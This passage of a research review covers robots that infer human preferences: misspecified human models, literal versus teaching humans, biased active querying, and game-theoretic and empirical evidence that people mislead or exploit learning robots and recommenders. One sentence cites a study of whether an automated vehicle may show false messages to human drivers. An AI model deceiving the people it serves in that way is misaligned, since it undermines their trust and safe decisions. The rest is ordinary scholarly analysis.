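Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. They assumed unlimited data and asked which wrong models still yield a reward that ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true reward. For the softer rule from the 2016 method, in which people choose better actions exponentially more often, they proved that the robot can be wrong only about the temperature, which is how randomly the person acts.

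Suppose a driver has the timid driver's preferences but is more erratic, so she behaves as if every score gap were half as large. She then yields to 67% of nudges instead of 80%. A car that doesn't account for this estimates the score gap between yielding and not yielding at 0.69 instead of 1.39, and it halves every other gap too. It underestimates how strong her preferences are but still ranks them correctly. A model in which people always take the best action can't account for any errors.

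If the robot only needs to know the person's best action, and not the whole ranking, the softer rule tolerates any pattern of randomness, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often. The commuter fails even this looser condition, because the model treats braking as a timid driver's best reply to a nudge, and she mostly holds her speed.

Another of their theorems explains why a robot that is wrong about what the person expects each action to lead to, or about how much the person values the future, is no longer guaranteed to infer even the best behaviour correctly. The response model is wrong about what the commuter expects the car to do, even though it is right about what she wants.

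Skalse and Abate note that their standard is exact, and that a nearly correct assumption would presumably give a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues have a formula for this, in which the divergence between person and model is at most a constant times the person's error about what follows from each action. With the grid's five possible moves, top reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98, that constant is 75,000. If the person puts the chance of slipping at 29% instead of 30%, the formula allows a divergence of more than 2,000 bits, while 0.84 bits was enough to ruin the car's inference about the commuter. The experiments therefore give much more reason than the formula does to expect a nearly correct assumption to give a nearly correct reward.

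In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person in a grid walks towards a small nearby reward because they can't see as far as the larger one. A robot that assumes they can see everything concludes that the small reward must be worth almost as much as the large one. Across random decision problems and a simulated car, wrongly assuming that people were noisily rational increased inference error far more than switching from one bias to another. So a robot can often learn from a person's mistakes if it knows which kind they make.

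According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), a more restrictive model of the person reduces the measurable error but increases the error that can't be measured, so designers can't fix inference error by assuming more about people.

### Taking an ordinary person for a teacher

A robot can also be wrong about whether the person is trying to help it learn. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if they just pursue their goal, and pedagogic if they choose actions to teach the robot what the goal is.

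In their example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route half the time. If it isn't, they always take the pavement. Starting from even odds, the robot should put the chance that grass is forbidden at two in three. A teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was. A robot that mistakes the literal person for a teacher therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, when the evidence supports only a two in three chance. The opposite mistake is less serious. If a teacher takes the pavement and the robot treats them as a literal person, it puts the chance at two in three when it could have been certain.

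Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every task where the person and the robot share a goal. A teacher picks demonstrations that help the literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person. With an ordinary person, it does at least as well as any other robot, because it is the best response to that person. A literal robot facing a teacher therefore never does worse than a teacher-expecting robot facing an ordinary person. The proof depends on the shared goal, so it doesn't extend to the driver who pretends to be distracted.

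They checked this on data from an earlier experiment with sixty people recruited online. Participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or make them lose two points. Half the task descriptions mentioned only the participant's own score, while the others added that a learner would see the demonstration and that the learner's points would count too. The robot then had to infer which colours were safe. It did significantly worse when it took ordinary participants for teachers than when it took teachers for ordinary participants, as the proof predicts. More surprisingly, a robot that treated everyone as an ordinary participant did slightly better even with teachers, though that difference was not significant.

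Part of the explanation is that people varied. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the ordinary participants, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that 70% share, the accuracy of the robot that expected a teacher fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop accounts for only part of the gap they saw with real people, and they attribute the rest to other departures from the model that they couldn't identify.

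A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' moves much better but did not make the robot more accurate. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small invented dataset, restated here in terms of drivers. A timid driver appears three times, braking twice and coasting once. An assertive driver appears six times, coasting twice and speeding up four times. One model reproduces these frequencies exactly. A second model wrongly has assertive drivers coasting two times in three, but it is better at identifying who is coasting. It gives "assertive" a probability of two thirds, which matches the data, while the exact model gives 50/50.

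The second model does better in this example because its mistake happens to cancel another error. The robot starts from even odds, although two thirds of the observations come from assertive drivers. If it started from the right odds, the exact model would do better. Real robots also have several wrong assumptions at once, so correcting only one can make their conclusions worse.

### Is a probing robot worse off than one that watches?

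As described earlier, a probing robot relies on its model twice, which could put it at a disadvantage. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) compared queries chosen for expected information gain with queries drawn at random from the situations the learner would later have to predict.

When the model class contained the truth, queries the learner chose reached the same accuracy as random ones, but sooner. When the truth was a curve and the model could only fit straight lines, a hundred chosen queries led to worse predictions than a hundred random ones. The gap widened as the best available line got further from the truth. In 1,000 simulated experiments on whether people accept gambles, adaptive questions also led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. The learner assumed that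 the simulated people weighed outcomes by expected utility, the textbook rule, but they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better.

Sloman and colleagues removed this bias in the line-fitting tests by having the model assume ten times as much noise. To find out why this worked, they gave the adjusted model the queries the original had chosen, and it did almost as well as with its own. The benefit therefore came from interpreting the answers more cautiously, not from asking better questions. For the commuter, assuming more noise would have about the same limited effect as the weaker belief update described earlier.

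A wrong human model can harm both the choice of queries and the interpretation of responses, and which harm is greater depends on the case. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) separates the two by giving a learner either the correct or the default level of human rationality at each step. In one setting, the correct level mattered most for choosing queries. In another, where the defaults overestimated people's rationality, the level used for interpretation had a significant effect.

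The most detailed recent account, *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025), splits a learner's squared prediction error into three parts: the gap between the truth and the best model available, the gap between that model and the one the learner ends up with, and a term for whether the two gaps point the same way. Suppose the best available model overstates a driver's chance of letting the car merge by 10 percentage points. If the data push the learned estimate up by another 10 points, the total error is 20 points, but if they push it down by 10, the errors cancel and the prediction is right by luck.

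Their bound on the error also contains a multiplier for unrepresentative data. The multiplier is the largest ratio, across all situations, of a situation's share of later use to its share of the tests. If real merges make up half of the cases where the car will need its estimate but only one in twenty of its tests, the multiplier is 10. The bound assumes that the learner tests every situation at least occasionally, so it gives no guarantee for a car that never tries a merge.

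However, unrepresentative data are not always harmful. Tang and colleagues compared several methods of collecting data in three simulated tasks: fitting a line to a curve, locating sound sources and timing blood samples. A method that also looked for cancelling errors did best in all three, even though it collected the least representative data in two of them. In the sound task, the standard information-gain method's error rose slightly as it gathered more data.

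Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, give another example of a learner that measures in the wrong places. The learner must find two objects by measuring signal strength at points it chooses. When some readings could be corrupted and its model didn't allow for this, the standard method explored poorly and failed to locate both. A version that gives less weight to suspicious readings found them. This weighting wouldn't help with the commuter, whose refusals don't look suspicious.

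Choosing queries can still be worthwhile with an imperfect model. In simulations of a robot learning a person's preferences, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that active querying sped up learning. But a linear reward model stopped improving while its error in predicting preferences was still above 10%, whereas a more flexible model kept improving.

These comparisons make probing look worse than it would against a car's real alternatives, because the random learner still makes queries, and in the right proportions. A car that keeps to its lane and watches tries neither nudges nor merges, so it learns almost nothing. That is safer than a confident error but doesn't help the car change lanes.

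### People who change during the interaction

Nearly all of these results describe a person who differs from the model but doesn't change over time. Skalse and Abate assume a stationary policy. The work on adaptive queries assumes that the same question would get the same distribution of answers at any time. Hong and colleagues include pilots who are still learning, but represent each one with a policy frozen part-way through training. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model uncertain or suboptimal people all treat the human policy as fixed over time.

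A few works let the person change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) recovers an agent's reward while the agent is still learning, in simple motion-planning problems. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) shows that an algorithm's correct estimate of how a person weighs the evidence can become wrong because the person learns. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), the learner's actions influence the person it is learning from, as when a robot opens doors in a maze for someone whose destination it doesn't know. This is closer to probing, but a person who responds to a robot's actions may still respond the same way in every encounter.

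The obvious way to handle a person who changes is to track the change, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an algorithm that can follow a reward as it jumps from one value to another. The algorithm's updates never shrink, so new evidence keeps its weight however much has come before. In the commuter's case, a car that updated this way would detect the fall from 80% to 30% sooner than one that weighed all her reactions equally. But it would infer that she had become assertive, because it can only represent changes in reward.

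## When does it pay a person to give misleading reactions or answers?

The commuter misleads the car without meaning to. A driver could also do it on purpose, by refusing to yield so that the car classifies her as assertive and stays out of her lane from then on. Whether this benefits her overall depends on how much she loses by refusing now and how much she gains later from the car's mistake.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that she is timid and that holding her speed while the car edges towards her costs her 3. This covers the fright and the small risk of a collision. Each later encounter in which the car gives way to her is worth 1. If one refusal is enough to make the car give way in n later encounters, she pays 3 and gains n. Posing as assertive therefore pays once more than three later encounters depend on the inference. In general, it pays if:

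refusals needed × cost of each refusal < later encounters that depend on the inference × value of each

Posing gains her nothing in later encounters where the car would have given way anyway. If heavy traffic would have kept it out of her lane half the time, she needs more than six later encounters instead of more than three. The car can also make posing less worthwhile by waiting for more evidence. If it acts only at odds of 16 to 1, she has to refuse twice in a row, for a loss of 6. If she can't be sure of meeting the car again, the threshold applies to the expected number of later encounters. With a fixed chance p of another meeting after each one, that number is p/(1 − p), which is above 3 only if p is above 75%.

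Posing can also lose her less than these figures suggest. Once the car puts the probability that she is assertive close to 1, it stops nudging, so she doesn't have to keep refusing. She also loses less with each refusal as she gets used to the car, because a nudge hardly frightens her once she has seen it retreat many times. If a refusal now loses her 0.5, one later encounter more than makes up for it. She may have begun refusing out of habit and continued because she noticed the benefit.

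### Strangers who meet once

The driver who pulls in front of cautious cars in a traffic queue is in a different position, because he may never see the same car again. Pulling in gains him a place at once. If he gave up 3 to look assertive, he would get nothing back, because no later encounter depends on how assertive he looked.

So exploiting a robot only requires predicting it, while a misleading reaction also requires that the robot's conclusion will affect something the person cares about. On anonymous roads we should therefore expect much more exploitation than misleading reactions. Misleading reactions make more sense for someone who shares a route, a kitchen or a workplace with the same robot, or who meets many robots that pool their records and can recognise her, provided the robot remembers her between meetings, since otherwise n is zero.

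A person can benefit from misleading a robot within seconds. A driver who stares straight ahead so that an autonomous car will classify him as distracted may do this only once in his life, but staring takes almost no effort, and the car decides whether to change lanes a moment later. The incentive to mislead depends on how many decisions the robot still has to make, and there may be one or two even in a one-time encounter.

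### What happens when the car expects posing

A car should treat a refusal as weaker evidence of assertiveness if timid drivers may be posing. In the original response model, a timid driver refuses 20% of nudges and an assertive one 80%, so one refusal raises the probability that the driver is assertive from 50% to 80%. If every timid driver poses and also refuses 80% of nudges, a refusal is equally likely from either type and the probability stays at 50%. Game theorists call this pooling, which means that people of different types behave in the same way, so their behaviour gives no evidence about their type.

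Posing can mislead the car even if only some timid drivers do it. If half of them pose, timid drivers refuse 50% of nudges overall. A refusal then raises the probability of "assertive" only to about 62%, and the expected information gain from a nudge drops from 0.28 bits to 0.07. A car that still used the original response model would put that probability at 80% after each refusal and would keep choosing nudges as if they were four times as informative as they are.

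After an uninformative refusal, the car's best action depends on its prior belief. With the payoffs used earlier, it should attempt a merge only if the driver is more likely to be timid than assertive. Suppose 60% of drivers are assertive and all the timid ones pose as assertive. The car learns nothing from a refusal, so it still puts the chance that the driver is assertive at 60% and stays out of the lane. The timid drivers get what they wanted, even though the car's estimate is accurate for the population it faces.

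If 60% of drivers are timid instead, a car that has learned nothing should merge, whether or not the driver refuses the nudge. Timid drivers then gain nothing by posing, so they stop. That makes refusals informative again, and posing becomes worthwhile. The balance is reached when about 56% of timid drivers pose. A refusal then leaves the car at even odds, so it does equally well by giving way or merging. If ten later encounters depend on its decision and it gives way after three refusals in ten, a timid driver gains 3 on average from each refusal, which equals what she loses by refusing. Neither side then gains by changing its behaviour, and the nudge still carries some information, though much less than the car's designers planned for.

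These situations are signalling games, in which one side chooses its behaviour to influence what the other side concludes. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) uses a signalling game to study the reverse case, in which an automated vehicle may display a false message to a human driver.

### Deceiving a leader that learns

The leader-follower game in the 2016 planner can't represent a driver who fakes reactions. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) argues that the driver in such planners accepts the car's future path as fixed "rather than try to influence it", which can make the car drive too aggressively. Security researchers have gone furthest in studying followers who do try to influence the leader.

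In a security game, a defender has too few guards for the targets she must protect. She commits to a schedule that protects each target with some probability. An attacker observes the schedule over time, though not where the guards are on a given day, and picks the target that suits him best. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service have used schedules based on such games. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker values, she can probe him by trying different schedules and seeing where he strikes. Algorithms for this assume that he always strikes the target he actually prefers.

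Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, showed what happens if he doesn't, using an example with one guard and two targets. In each cell, the first number is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Guard at B** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Losing either target is equally bad for the defender, but the attacker gets 3 from A and 1 from B. If she knows his payoffs, she guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects 3 × ¼ = ¾ from A and 1 × ¾ = ¾ from B. By the standard convention, an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender, so he attacks A. She loses ¼ on average.

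Now suppose he behaves throughout the learning phase as though A were worth only 1 to him. The defender concludes that he values the targets equally and splits the guard's time evenly. He then attacks A, which is unguarded half the time, so his real payoff is 3 × ½ = 1½, twice what he would get by behaving honestly. Her loss doubles to ½. If he keeps acting as someone who values both targets equally, she cannot detect the deception from his behaviour.

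Gan and colleagues proved that this pattern is general in security games. The attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to her maximin strategy, the schedule that is best against the attacker who would hurt her most. She could have worked out that schedule without knowing anything about the attacker, so she has learned nothing from probing. If the maximin schedule gives every target some protection and none of them full protection, every optimal lie leads to it. Under that condition, one lie that always works is to pose as a pure adversary, who gains exactly what the defender loses. Every kind of attacker can use this lie, and the defender then sees the same behaviour from each of them, which is pooling again.

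The proof leaves out whatever the attacker gives up during the learning phase. Gan and colleagues justify this by assuming that learning is quick and that both sides then repeat the learned outcome many times. In the timid driver's calculation, this means n is so large that the loss from refusing no longer matters. The result therefore has little bearing on someone who will deal with the robot only five times, and it overstates the danger wherever a misleading reaction requires a large sacrifice.

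The defender's loss also depends on which attacker types she considers possible. Gan and colleagues simulated randomly generated games and compared a defender who ignored manipulation with one who planned for it. Ignoring it made very little difference when the possible attackers were random, but a large difference when they added a pure adversary to the list, because every attacker then had a type worth imitating. Similarly, a timid driver can benefit from posing as assertive only because the car's list of types includes "assertive" and the car treats assertive drivers in a way she prefers.

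The lie also works only if the defender follows the learned schedule exactly. In the example, she could decide in advance to guard B only 49% of the time whenever she learns that an even split is best. An attacker who truly valued both targets equally would then attack B. To keep imitating that attacker, the impostor must also attack B, and he gets about ½ instead of the ¾ he would have had by being honest. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) likewise has the leader plan for a follower who may imitate another type.

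### How far a follower can push it

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to any leader-follower game with a finite number of actions. One of its examples fits a lane change, so the actions below have driving labels. Each cell gives the car's payoff first, then the driver's.

| | Driver makes room | Driver blocks |
|---|---|---|
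| **Car merges** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **Car holds back** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

The car gains only if it merges and the driver makes room. The driver does best, getting 1, when she makes room and the car holds back. Blocking is unpleasant and gets her 0.1 whatever the car does. If the car knows her payoffs, it commits to merging 90% of the time. Making room is then worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to her, the same as blocking, so she makes room. The car averages 0.9 and she averages 0.1.

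Suppose she reacts to the car's trials as though blocking were worth 0.9 to her, as it might be to an assertive driver. She now blocks unless the car holds back at least 90% of the time. The car infers that it can merge at most 10% of the time, and at that rate she makes room. Her true payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the car's falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The less blocking is really worth to her, the more she gains by exaggerating its value. Birmpas and colleagues point out that in games of this form, deception can multiply the follower's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor.

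By their main theorem, a follower who fakes payoffs can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin utility, the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does, and to no other outcome. In the table, the driver can always block, so the car can guarantee itself nothing and the driver can obtain any outcome. If the car could always slip into a gap behind her, at a value of 0.4 to the car, she could not push its payoff below 0.4 by pretending. A robot with a decent alternative that doesn't need the person's cooperation therefore has some protection, whatever it infers about the person.

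A follower's replies can be consistent with one another and still be insincere. In the simplest deception, a crude threat, the follower gives the reply he wants at one particular commitment by the leader and the most damaging reply to every other. The leader might notice some of these threats, because no real preferences would produce them. But Birmpas and colleagues proved that a follower who gives only replies that some set of preferences would produce can reach the same outcomes as one who makes arbitrary threats. They also showed that he can compute suitable fake preferences in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the game grows.

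These theorems describe followers who know the leader's payoffs, calculate the best lie and make no mistakes. Few drivers know how a car weighs a merge against a delay. But the lie in the lane-change example needs no calculation. Drivers can easily discover by trial and error that it helps to be stubborn when the car nudges, and they could get much of the benefit without finding the optimal amount of stubbornness. Whether many people bother to do this is an empirical question.

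### When both sides want the same thing

Gan and colleagues note that if the leader's and the follower's interests coincide completely, the follower has no reason to manipulate anything. Many robots are meant to work in this situation. A kitchen robot that helps a cook succeeds when the cook gets the meal she wants, so giving it a false impression of her wishes harms them both.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made this the basis of a formal model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to infer it during the game. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this is often the wrong choice in a shared game, because she may do better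 by accepting a little less reward now to show the robot what she wants.

In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At first, the robot considers all values of θ equally likely.

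Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is thinking only about her own turn would then conclude that θ is below 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot does best to act on the average of its belief, which is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

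When both sides play optimally, she makes one paperclip and one staple whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. A literal robot that sees one of each is therefore certain that θ is 0.5, when it could be anywhere in that range. The error is harmless in this game because making 50 of each is the right choice across the whole range. It would matter if the robot carried its conclusion over to a new task. For example, if its next machine could make either 100 paperclips or 95 staples and her true θ were 0.46, the staples would be worth 51.3 to her and the paperclips 46. The robot would make the paperclips, because it is certain that she values both equally and it can make more of them.

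A helpful driver can cause the same kind of mistake. Suppose a timid driver who would naturally give way to 80% of nudges gives way to 95%, to signal that the car is welcome. A car that estimates how strongly she prefers braking to holding her speed gets a score gap of 2.94, more than twice the true 1.39. The car correctly infers that she prefers braking, but it may then squeeze into spaces small enough to frighten her.

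Instructive behaviour often helps a literal robot more than it hurts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid, after which the robot has to act alone. A demonstrator who ignored the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. An instructive demonstrator visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot inferred the reward more accurately from instructive demonstrations on all three measures. Milli and Dragan's comparison of literal and teacher-expecting robots supports the same conclusion.

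However, the simulated demonstrator knew how the robot would interpret each path and chose its paths accordingly. Real people have to guess how the robot will interpret them, and their guesses differ. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) considers one user who teaches by passing through places with high reward and another who highlights places with low reward. If the robot assumes the second user teaches like the first, it takes a visit to a low-reward place as a recommendation. The proposed robot tries to infer the teaching style and the preference together, from the same demonstration.

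A robot that expects to be taught can make full use of a person's teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to find exact solutions to cooperative games between a person and a robot. In the larger games the researchers solved, the person taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she ended up better off. But in a solved game, both players follow the same plan. Without one, expecting to be taught may not help. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) includes a study with 20 university students as teachers and, for comparison, replaces the human teacher with one that chose at random. With the random teacher, the learner that expected teaching had no advantage over a naive one and its results varied much more, because it over-interpreted the data.

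Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach the robot quickly instead of ones that just do the task well. Familiarity with a robot thus changes how both cooperative and uncooperative people behave.

### Overstating an answer

Robots can also ask people directly. Someone who wants to influence the robot loses almost nothing by giving a false answer, which is a great advantage over a false reaction. The timid driver needed more than three later encounters to make up for the loss from a refusal. If misreporting a preference involves no loss, influencing a single later decision is enough to make it worthwhile.

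Suppose a household robot asks a resident how much room to leave when it passes her. It starts from a default of 100 centimetres and moves halfway towards her answer. She wants 140. If she says 140, the robot passes at 120, but if she says 180, it passes at 140. She isn't hostile, and she and the robot have the same aim, but she has learned to exaggerate because it under-reacts to her answers. If the robot records 180 as her true preference and uses it elsewhere, it might refuse to pass her in a corridor that only has room for the 140 centimetres she wants.

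Honest answers would also have worked in this example, but more slowly. If the robot keeps asking and moves halfway to the answer each time, a person who honestly answers 140 gets it to 120, then 130, then 135. So the incentive to overstate here comes mainly from impatience, and it disappears if the robot asks often enough.

The incentive to mislead is harder to remove when a robot serves people who disagree. Suppose two workers share a robot that hands them parts. It asks each for a pace between 0 and 20 parts per minute and uses the average. One wants 10 and the other wants 6, so if both are honest, they get 8. If the faster worker says 14, the average becomes 10, her ideal. The slower worker notices and lowers his answer, and she raises hers in return. They stop only at the ends of the scale, when she says 20 and he says 0. The pace is then 10, which suits her only because her ideal happens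 to be the middle of the scale.

The robot's estimate of what the two workers want is now much worse than its choice of pace. It puts their preferred paces 20 parts per minute apart, when the real difference is 4. It also can't tell one fast worker from another, because with one worker answering 0, a colleague who wanted any pace from 10 to 20 would say 20. Designers can choose questions that reward truthful answers, but a plain average rewards exaggeration whenever people expect the robot to act on what they say.

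### Evidence that people do this

The best controlled evidence comes from recommendation systems, which face much the same inference problem as a probing robot. A platform plays a song, records the listener's reaction and updates its estimate of their taste. It usually assumes that the reaction depends on the song and not on how the listener expects the platform to use that reaction.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested that assumption with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations. The researchers varied only what they told participants. They told half that the system would learn their taste and recommend songs to them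 at the end, and the rest that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told a third group nothing about this.

People who thought the system tracked their likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought it tracked their listening time. People who were told nothing fell in between. The instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, yet people who got those instructions liked or disliked fewer songs than people who were told nothing. This suggests that people acted on their own idea of what the system would learn, and not just on what the experimenters seemed to want.

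Expecting personal recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skip more songs within the first five seconds and listen to each song for less time. Cen and colleagues interpret this as people giving up some enjoyment now to train the system for later. In their formal model, a person with only one interaction left has no reason to do this and does what she enjoys.

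The people with the most to gain from recommendations also seemed to respond most to the prospect of getting them. That prospect added 4.7 likes and dislikes among frequent users of music recommendation services, compared with 1.5 among infrequent users. The difference is statistically significant but imprecise, because only about 200 participants were infrequent users.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. If people changed their behaviour to get better recommendations, telling them what the system tracked should have mattered most to those who expected to receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they called surprising. They suggest that people bring habits from the services they use at home. They also counted how many likes people gave but could not check whether the likes were sincere. Someone who presses "like" on more of the songs she enjoys is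 giving the system better information, which is closer to the teacher with the paperclips than to the driver posing as assertive.

The survey at the end of the study gives clearer evidence of insincere reactions. One participant had liked a song they hated because they wanted more music by the same band. Another said they clicked "like" on YouTube for things they disliked and "dislike" for things they liked, so that the site couldn't pigeonhole them. Several ignored songs they enjoyed for fear of getting too many similar ones. About 47% described changing their behaviour on real platforms to influence what they would see, 28% said they didn't, and the remaining answers were unclear. These percentages are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and its results varied a good deal.

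*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Some participants heard that their decisions would train an AI system to play the game. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' own faculty, participants who thought they were training the system held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. It reports that each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and that the sums were between $1 and $6.

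Like the timid driver, these participants could take the better payoff now or give it up to change what a learner would conclude, and a noticeable number gave it up. They seem to have wanted to make the system fair, though, rather than to gain an advantage over it. They also went on holding out for fair offers after hearing that their decisions no longer trained anything. A driver who began by posing as assertive might likewise become less yielding, so that a car that classified her as assertive would be correct.

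Experiments that test when people benefit from misleading a robot are hard to find. Many studies have people answer a robot's questions, but they measure how well the robot learns. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), ten people taught a robot their preferences by choosing between pairs of options, and the researchers measured how efficiently it learned. The robot chose questions that also revealed what it had concluded so far. This helps a cooperative person correct the robot, but it would equally help someone trying to mislead it see how much each answer had changed its conclusions. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared pairs of robot trajectories, and the researchers assessed the learned rewards, the participants' workload and how easy they found the choices. Participants in such studies rarely have anything to gain by exaggerating, so their answers can't show how people would respond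 when exaggerating would benefit them.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) comes closer to the case of the two workers. Participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. In some conditions, the robot told participants what it believed. A participant who saw the robot moving the fork toward the wrong side of the plate could have responded by teaching a more extreme arrangement than she wanted. The researchers asked participants how much the robot had learned, how confident they were in their teaching and whether the co-teacher had changed the robot in ways they didn't understand. Researchers could measure overstatement directly with small changes to this set-up, such as having the co-teacher openly want a different arrangement and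 recording each participant's true preference.

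## Do people learn a robot's pattern over repeated encounters?

The example of the commuter who stops braking for nudges is made up, including her drop from 80% to 30%. To find out whether real people change like this, researchers have to record how the same person reacts to the same robot over many encounters, and few have done so. The most direct attempt is *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022).

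### Twelve rounds with the same car

Their simulated car chose its moves as the leader in a leader-follower game, as the 2016 car did, and planned as if the driver would always pick the best reply. Its reward fell as the driver's speed rose, so it acted to slow people down, for example by merging in front of them. Drivers earned points for making progress without crashing or leaving the road, and they could see their score. The car planned as if drivers wanted exactly what the score rewarded, and it treated every round as a separate game.

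Participants met the automated car twelve times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Online, 45 people watched an animation of how each encounter began, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Ten others drove a simulator in person with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far up the road they got in a fixed time. These ten first practised without the automated car until they reached expert-level scores, because they might otherwise have improved just by getting better at the simulator.

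Online participants passed the car more often in the last round than in the first (p < .001). Sagheb and colleagues don't report how many people changed their answer, but this can be calculated from their test statistics. When every answer is either yield or pass, the statistic Z equals the number of people who switched to passing minus the number who switched to yielding, divided by the square root of the total number who switched. For each road setting, only one pair of whole-number counts gives the Z value reported in the extended version of the work, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025).

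| Setting | Z (size) | Yielded first, passed last | Passed first, yielded last | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 4.583 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| Intersection | 3.838 | 20 | 2 | 23 |
| Roundabout | 1.155 | 8 | 4 | 33 |

The totals, 49 switches to passing and 6 to yielding, also reproduce the published test statistic for all three settings together, 5.798. On the highway, almost half the participants switched from yielding to passing and nobody switched the other way. But in every setting, more than half gave the same answer in the first and last rounds, and the counts don't distinguish those who may have passed both times from those who may have yielded both times. The roundabout change was not significant (p = .248). People rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

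The ten in-person drivers got further in their last round than in their first in all three settings. Dividing each published t value by the square root of ten gives an average gain of 0.76 standard deviations on the highway, 0.98 at the intersection and 1.77 at the roundabout, where the standard deviation measures how much the gains varied between drivers. These are large effects, but the estimates are imprecise with only ten people. The combined test looks stronger than it should because it treats the thirty results, three from each driver, as if they came from thirty different people.

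The change therefore appeared within twelve encounters per setting. A commuter who met the car every working day would have twelve encounters in under two and a half weeks, although simulated rounds are much closer together than commutes. The tests compare only the first round with the last, so they don't show whether drivers changed gradually or all at once. By their last setting, drivers had also met the car in the other two and may have carried over some of what they had learned.

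### Longer runs, and a drone

In the 2025 paper's longer study, twenty college-age drivers each completed 180 rounds, 30 on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three cars. One car used the fixed model, another added random noise to its movements, and the third planned with a model of how drivers adapt. At first, all three cars slowed drivers down or made them yield. Sagheb and colleagues observed that by the end, drivers had found ways around the influence of the first two cars, but the third still affected them. The statistical tests compare the cars across all rounds, not early rounds with late ones, so the evidence that the first two cars' influence faded comes from plots and example drives.

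Unlike the earlier study, this one also reported drivers' impressions. With the fixed-model car, drivers found the car easier to predict and felt that they had changed their own inputs less than with the car that modelled their adaptation. These ratings suggest that drivers could anticipate the fixed-model car, but they don't show what drivers had noticed, for example whether a driver could have said that the car gives up if she speeds up early. The researchers inferred that drivers had learned this.

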